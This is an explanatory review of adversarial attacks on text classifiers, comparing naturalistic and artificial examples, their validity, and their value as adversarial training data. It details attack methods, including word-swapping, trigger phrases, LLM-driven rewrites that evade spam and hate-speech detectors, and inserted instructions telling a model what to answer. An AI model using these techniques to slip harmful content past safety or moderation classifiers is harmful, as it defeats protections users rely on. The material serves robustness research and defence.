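# Naturalistic and artificial adversaries: which fool classifiers better, and which make better training data

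## What naturalistic and artificial adversaries are and how they are compared

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a review as positive or negative, or a file as malware or harmless. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting many internal numbers, called parameters, using correctly labeled examples. An adversarial example, or adversary, is an input that someone has built or chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label even though the correct one is clear.

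Many papers reserve the term "adversarial example" for an input that the model got right before someone changed it slightly. This usage comes from image recognition, where researchers found that altering pixels too slightly for people to notice could change the model's label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) preferred a broader definition that covers any input an attacker supplies to cause a mistake, including sentences that a person or a language model writes from scratch.

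Naturalistic adversaries, which some studies call realistic, are adversarial examples that could plausibly turn up in real use. Artificial adversaries are those that real use would rarely or never produce. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) shows two attacks on the same line of a film review, "This film offers many delights and surprises", which a classifier built on the language model BERT had correctly labelled positive. The TextFooler attack changed the line to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". The paper's own attack, also called BAE, changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". The classifier labelled both new versions negative. A person might well have written the BAE sentence, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing the TextFooler one.

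TextFooler and BAE both look for the words that most influence the classifier and replace those first. TextFooler picks words with similar meanings from a fixed numerical map of the vocabulary, mostly without regard to the rest of the sentence. BAE hides the word and has a language model fill the gap, so the new word tends to fit the words around it. When three annotators scored sentences from one review dataset for naturalness on a scale of 1 to 5, the originals averaged 4.26, BAE's versions 3.91 and TextFooler's 3.17.

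In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) compared such attacks using machine-generated examples for hate speech detection and for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They claim that naturalistic adversaries often fool classifiers less than artificial ones do, though this depends on the evaluation setting, and that naturalistic adversaries can be the better defence when developers train a model on them. They judge an attack partly by how often it fools the model and partly by how useful its examples are for improving robustness under realistic conditions, for instance by exposing social biases that the model has learned. By that standard, an attack with a modest success rate can be better than one that succeeds more often, if training on its examples corrects errors that users would actually meet.

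### Natural, valid, feasible

Words like "realistic" cover three separate properties. Naturalness is whether people find an example coherent, well formed and likely to be human-made. Gabriel and colleagues asked their annotators a similar question. Validity is whether people judge that the example still has the label it is scored against. Feasibility is whether the example could exist, physically or technically.

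A more natural adversarial example can be less valid. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about texts from nine word-changing attacks. Participants suspected computer involvement in 50.6% of BAE's texts, 61.5% of TextFooler's and 21.4% of the unaltered originals, so BAE's texts looked more natural than TextFooler's. But when the same people labelled each text positive or negative, they gave BAE's texts the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. They gave TextFooler's texts the original label 85.9% of the time, nearly as often as they did for the originals (88.8%).

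The way BAE works suggests why. A language model replacing "good" in "the food was good" may well choose "bad", which reads naturally but reverses the review. If that happens, a classifier that labels the new review negative is correct, even though the attack is counted as a success. Garg and Ramakrishnan raised this case and added a filter that rejects replacements when the old and new sentences have too low a similarity score. In their test, which used three annotators and samples of 100 sentences per dataset, BAE's replacements kept the label slightly better than TextFooler's. Their result conflicts with the later survey, which deserves more weight because it was much larger and was done by people who had built neither attack.

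Feasibility matters most when the input isn't text. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) describes detectors for botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that work from summaries of network traffic. One summary might contain the total number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. Suppose these are 12,000, 4 and 3,000. An attack that lowers only the last number to 2,500 may well evade the detector, but no real traffic could have that summary, because 12,000 divided by 4 is 3,000. By contrast, "pKorly executed comedy", produced by a character-swapping attack called DeepWordBug, is feasible, and any reader can tell that the review is bad, but it doesn't look like normal writing.

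How much naturalness matters depends on whom the attacker has to fool. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to stay up, so they will tolerate odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Malware has to keep working but doesn't need to look natural. A television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant has to sound innocent to anyone in the room.

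Studies weigh these properties differently, so they classify the same attack differently. Gabriel and colleagues use TextFooler as an artificial baseline. Dyrmishi and colleagues, in their hardening study, count it as realistic because its synonym swaps aim to respect the four kinds of language constraint described by Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. A finding that "realistic" examples make good training data may therefore be based on an attack that another paper calls artificial, so it is safer to compare results by the name of the attack than by these labels.

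### Changing the numbers or changing the object

A classifier works on numbers, so software first converts the email, image or program into a list of them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) represents this conversion as a function $\varphi$ that maps a real object $z$ to a feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$. An attacker can therefore change either the object or the feature vector.

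A feature-space attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ directly to an object's feature vector $x$, chosen so that the classifier $g$ mislabels $x + \delta$. The size of $\delta$ is usually limited. A problem-space attack applies a sequence of edits $T$ to the object $z$, chosen so that $g$ gives the wrong label to the edited object's features, $\varphi(T(z))$.

For images, feature-space and problem-space attacks differ little, because the pixels are more or less the features. Software is harder because many programs can share one feature vector and many feature vectors match no program, so an attacker who finds a promising $x + \delta$ often cannot work backwards to a file with those features. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore ask anyone designing a problem-space attack to state four constraints: which edits the attacker can make, which behaviour must survive them, how the result should look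 to a human analyst, and which routine clean-up steps, such as stripping dead code, it must withstand. The constraints on edits, behaviour and appearance correspond roughly to feasibility, validity and naturalness.

A constrained feature-space attack falls between the two. It changes feature values but preserves the relationships between them, such as total bytes equalling connections times bytes per connection. Attacks that edit the real object can still produce artificial examples, as DeepWordBug does when it edits actual sentences.

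### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} \; L(\theta, \, x_i+\delta_i, \, y_i)$$

This version averages over $n$ training examples. Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to the input, $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change to each input that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the developer chooses parameters that keep the average loss low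 despite those changes.

Finding the exact worst case is usually out of reach, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an image, where $S$ might allow each pixel to move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, PGD goes like this:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the permitted range around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction that makes the model's error worse.
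3. Move every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. If the result lies outside the permitted range, bring it back to the nearest point inside. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, or until the loss stops rising.

One round of PGD is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry. PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient. A black-box attack such as BAE uses only the model's outputs. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their best model for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs,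 classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described even this narrow problem of small perturbations as largely unsolved.

This method is hard to apply directly to text, because a small change to the numbers that represent "good" does not produce another word. Text attacks therefore mostly try substitutions and keep the ones that make the classifier do worse. The dispute about naturalism is over which changes to include in $S$. Developers can include changes that are easy to produce but that no user would make, and hope the protection extends to other changes, or they can include naturalistic changes, which take more work to produce.

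Developers train on adversarial examples in several ways, which Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish in the hardening study. Continuous adversarial training follows the formula closely. The developer generates fresh examples against the current parameters throughout training, which takes roughly eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. In one-off retraining, the developer runs an attack over the training data once, adds the results to the original data and trains again. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and ends with some rounds on adversarial examples only. Gabriel and colleagues fine-tuned already trained classifiers on just 150 examples, which is too few to expect the same effect as continuous training.

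### Four tests

The simplest test is whether an attack fools its target model. This is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model err, normally counting only inputs it got right before the attack. Papers also report accuracy after the attack, which is easy to confuse with the success rate. If a model gets 90 of 100 inputs right and an attack makes it get 45 of those wrong, the success rate is 50% and the accuracy after the attack is 45%.

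Even here, which attack works better can depend on the classifier. On Amazon reviews, Garg and Ramakrishnan found that TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 96% to 30%, while BAE, limited to replacing words, cut it to 36%. Against a simpler convolutional network, BAE was the stronger attack, cutting accuracy from 82% to 16%, while TextFooler cut it to 42%. They suspected that the BERT classifier was more resistant to BAE because BAE also uses BERT to choose its replacements.

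A transfer test checks whether examples built to fool one model also fool another. It helps separate weaknesses that many classifiers share from those specific to a single network. An attack that closely follows one model's parameters may work very well against that model and poorly against others, so a naturalistic attack that is less effective on the target model can match it on a second classifier.

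The remaining tests concern defence. After adversarial training, researchers can measure the new model's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs produced by a named attack. This may be the attack used in training or a new one, and good results against the training attack are little evidence of robustness to any other. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) pointed out that some researchers build one fixed set of adversarial examples and reuse it for every model, while others run the attack again on each retrained model. The fixed set is an easier test because its examples target the old model's weaknesses, which the new model may not share. Papers that did not specify which method they used have reached conflicting conclusions.

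The last test uses an independent test set, which comes from a different source than the training data and is built without attacking the model under test. For hate speech, Gabriel and colleagues used HateCheck, which tests 29 abilities that a hate speech classifier should have. Such tests come closest to measuring whether the model has improved in general, though a set of ordinary-looking sentences may favour a model trained on ordinary-looking adversaries. Researchers also need to check clean accuracy, the score on ordinary inputs, because a defence that greatly lowers it is of little use.

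### How invalid examples can reverse a ranking

All of these numbers rely on the assumption that the labels used to score the adversarial examples are still correct. When they aren't, the ranking of two attacks can reverse. The table illustrates this with invented figures. Each attack is given 100 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, and human readers then check every altered review that changed the classifier's answer.

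| Invented numbers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on which the classifier's answer changed | 80 | 50 |
| Of these, reviews that readers still give the original label | 30 | 45 |
| Success rate before the check | 80% | 50% |
| Success rate after the check | 30% | 45% |

Attack A loses its comfortable lead once someone reads its output, because in 50 of its 80 successes the attack had changed the review's meaning or made the review impossible to judge.

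Filtering also reversed the ranking of two attacks in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark assembled from many existing attacks. On MNLI, an inference task, T3, which rebuilds sentences using their grammatical structure, had a success rate of 91.2% before filtering. TextBugger, which introduces typos such as "fo01ish", had 69.4%. After filtering, T3 fell to 3.4% and TextBugger, whose typos people could still read easily, fell to 8.9%. Invalid labels explain only part of the fall. Automatic filters also removed examples that failed to fool two other models and, for word-level attacks, those that changed more than 15% of the words. These filters removed some 60 to 80% of examples. Annotators checked the rest, and an example was kept only if at least four of five agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

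Such checks are straightforward for classifiers, since people only have to agree on a label. Attacks on chatbots are harder to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges of these attacks substantially overstate their success compared with human labels.

Invalid examples also make training data worse. If a developer trained the classifier on all 80 of attack A's successes with their original labels, up to 50 of them would teach it to label complaints as praise.

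## Synonym-swapping attacks held to stricter language rules

The main early evidence that requiring natural text makes an attack less successful comes from Morris and colleagues. They kept TextFooler's search method but tightened the rules about which words it could swap. On one set of movie reviews, its success rate against a BERT classifier fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. This drop probably overstates the effect of requiring natural text, because most of it came from rules about meaning rather than natural wording. Those rules also seem to have rejected many examples that readers would still have labelled correctly.

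### How TextFooler finds its swaps

A 20-word review with 50 possible replacements for each word has more than $10^{34}$ altered versions, so no attack can try them all. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, proposed a shortcut: find the words that the classifier relies on most and change those first. TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it does need the classifier's confidence in each label. It works like this:

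1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. For a word $w_i$ in a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, the importance score is $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$, where $F_Y$ is the confidence in $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word. If the deletion alone changes the label, add the rise in confidence in the new label.
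2. Rank the words by this score and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the top word, look up its 50 nearest neighbours in a numerical map of the vocabulary that places synonyms close together. Keep those whose cosine similarity to the original word (1 means the same direction on the map) exceeds a cut-off.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, and candidates that make the whole sentence too dissimilar from the original according to a second model, a sentence encoder.
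5. If any remaining candidate flips the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise use the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and go on to the next word.

Much of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks words for replacement. On the movie reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

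They also had people check the output, using 100 movie reviews and 100 inference examples, with two judges for each task. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions matched on 92% of the reviews and 85% of the inference examples. The judges scored the altered reviews 4.01 out of 5 for grammar, against 4.22 for the originals, and the similarity in meaning was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. If these figures were right, TextFooler's examples would already be valid and fairly natural.

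### Four kinds of rule

Morris and colleagues thought many of the examples were worse than that. To test them, they sorted the rules an attack might have to follow into four kinds and illustrated them with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

A semantics rule requires the altered text to keep its meaning, so changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks it. A grammaticality rule forbids new errors, such as "Shall I compares thee". An overlap rule limits how many characters may change, which excludes heavy misspelling like "5umm3r's". A non-suspicion rule requires that readers not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and keeps the meaning, but it breaks this last rule because nobody would attribute it to Shakespeare.

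The semantics rule is an imperfect stand-in for validity. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The grammaticality and non-suspicion rules have more to do with naturalness.

Morris and colleagues then asked crowdworkers whether TextFooler's changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They used 100 successful examples from each dataset and collected ten ratings per example. They wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, an older synonym-swapping attack, averaged 2.70.

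The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap between these scores and the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported. Their judges were asked whether two sentences were similar, and sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when a swap has ruined the meaning. For example, TextFooler turned a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

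LanguageTool, a free rule-based grammar checker, also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Crowdworkers shown a shuffled mix of original and altered movie reviews marked 57% of the altered ones and 19% of the originals as computer-altered.

### Tightening the rules

TFAdjusted, Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, keeps the original's greedy search but requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's cut-off as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues put it at 0.5. TFAdjusted also requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between the old and new text, and it rejects any swap that makes LanguageTool report a new error.

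The researchers set both thresholds from human ratings. Crowdworkers first rated pairs of words on whether one could replace the other without changing a sentence's meaning, and these ratings led to the word threshold of 0.9. Keeping that fixed, the researchers generated examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

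The swaps that survive can be tiny. Changing "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive. The average rating for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, and to 4.18 on the shorter movie reviews, but was just under the target on Yelp, at 3.94. People correctly told altered reviews from real ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2% with TextFooler but still above the 50% expected from guessing.

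The table gives the success rates on all five datasets. SNLI and MNLI are inference tasks, and the others are reviews. The last three columns show the rates when Morris and colleagues removed one of TFAdjusted's rules and kept the other two.

| Attack success (%) | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word-similarity rule | No sentence-similarity rule | No grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
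| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| Movie reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

Removing the word-similarity rule restores most of the attack's power, and on IMDB it raises the success rate slightly above TextFooler's. Removing the grammar checker adds less than two percentage points on any dataset. The requirement to keep the meaning therefore accounts for most of the drop in success, and the requirement for correct grammar for very little. However, this test removes only one rule at a time. A grammar checker has little left to reject once only very close synonyms remain, so it might lower the success rate more if it were the only rule.

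The search method affects an attack's success rate much less than the language rules do. TextFooler changes one word at a time and never revisits a change. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most promising ones and repeats. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, but GeneticAttack had used a stricter word-similarity cut-off, so the comparison was unfair. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on the movie reviews under the same rules. Under TextFooler's loose rules, the greedy search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic search 95.0%. Under TFAdjusted's rules, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search gained at most four points and needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier, while switching to the stricter rules lowered the success rate by about 80 points.

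### How many of the lost examples were invalid?

Reviews whose sentiment had really changed probably account for only part of the fall in TextFooler's success rate from 86.6% to 10.6%. If they accounted for all of it, the fall would not be evidence about naturalness. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the original label, and every one of those texts had fooled a classifier. If the same share held for the movie reviews used by Morris and colleagues, discarding the texts that readers labelled differently would lower the success rate to about 74%. Discarding instead the 57% that crowdworkers took for computer-altered would leave about 37%. Both estimates are far above 10.6%, but they are rough, because the two studies attacked different models and the survey used only texts of up to 50 words.

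Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts, of which TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. The stricter rules rightly blocked some of TextFooler's changes, such as "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which turns a complaint into something like praise. But they also blocked a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which fooled BERT, kept the faint praise intact and would hardly be noticed by a reader. This is a likely side effect of choosing thresholds by average rating, because a cut-off strict enough to raise the average to 4 has to exclude many individual examples that people would have accepted.

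In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. This figure isn't directly comparable with the survey's 85.9%, because Hauser and colleagues had people evaluate individual word substitutions, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for the sentiment of the whole text. A review can contain a poor synonym and still be obviously positive. The sentiment of the whole text is the relevant test for a sentiment classifier, since its job is to get the label right. The stricter standard makes more sense for inference, where one changed word can decide the answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of changing "kid" to "girl", which matters because "a kid is running" doesn't imply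 that a girl is running.

The survey also raises doubt about TFAdjusted's perfect grammar score. Across all nine attacks, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported introduced errors in 40.6%. TFAdjusted's examples were filtered and scored by LanguageTool, so they may contain new errors that it missed. Clarity of meaning was a better guide to whether people found a text natural. They suspected a computer in 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

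An attack can produce text that both reads naturally and keeps its original label. FGA, a faster descendant of GeneticAttack that changes at most a fifth of the words, kept the label in 84.2% of cases. People suspected a computer's involvement in 46.5% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine attacks and lower even than for BAE, which often changed the label.

### Training on the stricter examples

Morris and colleagues also tested whether the better examples make better training data. They ran both attacks on the 9,595 movie reviews in the training set, which produced 7,382 adversarial examples from TextFooler and 825 from TFAdjusted. They added each batch to a separate copy of the training set, fine-tuned BERT on each copy for ten passes and averaged the results over five random seeds.

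Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered clean accuracy, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. When the researchers attacked the retrained models using 1,000 test reviews, they found no significant change in robustness to either attack.

This only weakly supports the idea that training on naturalistic adversaries protects a model better. TextFooler contributed nine times as many examples, so the slight drop in accuracy they caused may come from their quantity, their quality or both. A fairer test would have used 825 examples from each attack. Neither set of examples made the model more robust, so the experiment cannot show that one protects better.

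Jin and colleagues did find gains when they added TextFooler's successful examples to the training data and retrained BERT from scratch. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on the movie reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between random seeds, and even between stages of training the same model, so they suspect that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model per dataset and been lucky.

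Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, tested the defence more thoroughly. They made new examples before each of three passes through the data, rather than one batch in advance, by attacking the current model until they had examples equal to 20% of the training set. They repeated each experiment three times. They also compared two sources of replacement words. Their attack A2T takes close synonyms from a word map, as TextFooler does, but under stricter constraints. A variant, A2T-MLM, has BERT propose words that fit the context, as BAE does, so its sentences should read more smoothly but drift further from the original meaning.

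| BERT classifier (%) | Ordinary training | Trained on A2T | Trained on A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of A2T, IMDB | 42.9 | 12.7 | 34.5 |
| Success of TextFooler, IMDB | 85.0 | 66.0 | 88.2 |
| Success of TextFooler, movie reviews | 91.6 | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| Success of BAE, movie reviews | 52.6 | 51.5 | 43.8 |
| Clean accuracy, IMDB | 94.0 | 94.5 | 93.1 |
| Clean accuracy, movie reviews | 85.4 | 85.6 | 83.8 |
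| Accuracy on Yelp after training on IMDB | 92.1 | 92.5 | 90.7 |

Training on A2T gives strong protection against A2T itself. It also helps noticeably against TextFooler on IMDB, but hardly at all on the short movie reviews. The result on the short reviews agrees fairly well with Morris and colleagues, who found no effect there, but not with Jin and colleagues, who found a gain of seven points on the same reviews.

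Training on the contextual swaps lowered clean accuracy on all four of Yoo and Qi's datasets, while training on the synonyms raised it on three and lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI by about a tenth of a point. Yoo and Qi attribute the difference to BERT often proposing words that reverse the meaning, so that the model trains on wrong labels. If they are right, fluent examples make poor training data unless someone also controls their meaning. A2T-MLM's one clear advantage is that it protects better on the movie reviews against BAE, which chooses its words in the same way.

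### Newer word swaps and trigger phrases

Recent word-swapping attacks still face the trade-off. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, built a genetic attack with no rules about parts of speech or similarity of meaning. On movie reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% under BAE and 59.8% under A2T. But it changed 21% of the words, while BAE changed 14% and A2T 12%. Because the attack has both a different search method and looser rules, the comparison can't separate their effects, which is also the flaw in comparing TextFooler with GeneticAttack.

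BeamAttack, described in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), did well on automatic scores but came last among the competing teams when people read its output. They judged that 7% of the samples kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these samples targeted a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which may have led to more drastic edits. *LBA* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge five recent attacks that have access only to the classifier's label, not its confidence. On movie reviews, 61–66% of the altered texts passed its check for consistency with the original, and 28–38% passed its check for fluency.

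Misspellings can still fool models more often than synonyms. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences about long answers to questions, includes a test on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. TextFooler changed the model's prediction in 15.6% of cases and DeepWordBug, the character-swapping attack, in 25%. The same altered texts lowered GPT-4o's performance by about 3% for TextFooler and 9% to 10% for DeepWordBug.

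A trigger phrase is a short string of words that an attacker puts in front of any input to change the classifier's label. Earlier methods found gibberish such as "zoning tapping fiennes". Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, restricted the search to common grammatical patterns and penalised phrases that the language model GPT-2 found improbable. Their grammatical triggers were about as strong as the unrestricted ones. They lowered accuracy from 91% to about 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative reviews, while the older method lowered both to 9%.

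These triggers appear to gain naturalness without losing effectiveness, but their wording may change the sentiment of the review. The phrase for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A person who sees those words in front of a glowing review may reasonably label the result negative, or not know how to label it. The older method's best triggers on this dataset had the same problem ("sucks lifeless lifeless"), and adding "bad bad bad" cut accuracy to 38%. A trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes" doesn't express an opinion of the film. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not ask people to relabel the reviews, so their success rates may largely reflect changed sentiment.

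After 100 rounds of generating triggers and retraining on reviews that contained them, the model's accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3% to 49%, and its accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly, from 82% to 84%. But a model could achieve much of the gain under attack by learning to ignore the first few words of a review, and the study did not compare grammatical triggers with gibberish as training data.

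### Letting a language model rewrite the text

Rewriting a whole passage gives an attacker far more freedom than swapping words. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) automates this with several language models. One explains why the target classifier chose its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the result's similarity to the original. If the rewrite fails to fool the target or differs too much from the original, the system tries again, up to eight times.

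The targets were two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which had to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Against GPT-4o, the rewrites succeeded on 47% to 97% of inputs, depending on the dataset. An earlier method that asks a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without this feedback succeeded on at most 1.2% of inputs against either model. An openly artificial attack, which inserts instructions telling the model what to answer, succeeded on at most 6% against GPT-4o but 38% to 100% against Llama. A simple detector built on a language model caught every inserted instruction but missed at least 95% of the rewrites.

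On these numbers, naturalistic attacks have overtaken artificial ones, at least against GPT-4o. Validity is again a problem, because only a language model checked whether the rewrites kept their meaning. When Sultana and colleagues read some themselves, they found hate speech that had become less aggressive, spam without its links and phone numbers, and fake news with invented scenarios added. A simpler version of the system, in which a single model both plans and writes the changes, often reduced the spam messages it aimed at Llama to fragments, which still got high similarity scores. A classifier that no longer flags a softened insult may be correct, so the 97% success rate on hate speech is probably too high, but we can't tell by how much without human labels.

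Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, provide better evidence. They attacked a classifier that labels personal accounts as truthful or deceptive. Llama 3.3 had up to ten attempts to rewrite each account to get the opposite label, and received the classifier's confidence after each one. The researchers told it to keep the meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. They dropped 52 of its 330 attempts for being too short. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically the original and rewritten accounts followed from a short summary of the original. They rated Llama's versions no lower than the originals.

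Llama made deceptive accounts pass as truthful 90.6% of the time but made truthful accounts look deceptive only 4.2% of the time, a difference that an average of the two would hide. Pfründer and colleagues' text analysis suggests that Llama makes the same generic changes whatever the goal, and that the classifier happens to treat those changes as signs of truth. So an attack can preserve a text's meaning and still succeed very often, but here that depended on whether Llama's usual changes matched the target label.

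## Generated hate speech and inference examples

An attacker can have a language model write a new text instead of altering an existing one. If the result reads like something a person would post, a classifier that gets it wrong would probably make similar mistakes in real use. NaturalAdversaries, Gabriel and colleagues' method, finds the words that a classifier relies on and then has a language model write new text around them. People generally found its examples more natural than those of TextFooler and HotFlip, another word-swapping attack. Its examples fooled the target classifier far less often than TextFooler's did, while the difference from HotFlip's could be due to chance. There is little evidence that they make better training data. The gain was less than two points on one of two tests, and there is no sign that anyone repeated the run.

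### Finding the words that matter

Classifiers often rely on words that have little to do with the task. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The program gave a lot of weight to the word "Posting", because 99% of the training posts containing that word were about atheism. A post about Christianity could therefore fool the program by containing "Posting", and no reader would find it odd.

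They discovered this with a method called LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words removed and records the classifier's answer to each copy. It then fits a simple model that predicts those answers from the words that remain. Let $f(u)$ be the probability that the classifier gives copy $u$ a certain label, and let $u'$ be a list of ones and zeros showing which words the copy kept. The simple model is a weighted sum, $g(u') = w \cdot u'$, and LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

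$$\sum_{u} \pi_x(u)\,\bigl(f(u) - g(u')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(u) = e^{-D(x,u)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The factor $\pi_x(u)$ makes copies count for more when they are close to the original text $x$. $D$ is the distance between a copy and $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the factor falls as that distance grows. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ limits how many words can have a nonzero weight, and Gabriel and colleagues allow 20. A word's weight is its influence score.

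For the white-box version, they used integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. An ordinary gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, so it misses an input whose effect has levelled off. Take a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is entirely responsible for the output. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

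$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the rise in output. With several inputs, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For text, $x_i$ is the set of numbers that represents the $i$-th token (a word or part of a word), and the baseline is a row of padding tokens, which should carry no information.

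### Writing new text around them

Gabriel and colleagues scored texts from two datasets that people had written to fool classifiers: DynaHate, from Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, and ANLI, from *Adversarial NLI* (2019). They kept the texts that the target classifier had labelled correctly and picked out the most influential 20% of tokens in each. Then they trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on sequences made up of the influential tokens, the correct label and the full text $S$, in that order. Training minimises

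$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\log P(S_i \mid S_1,\ldots,S_{i-1})$$

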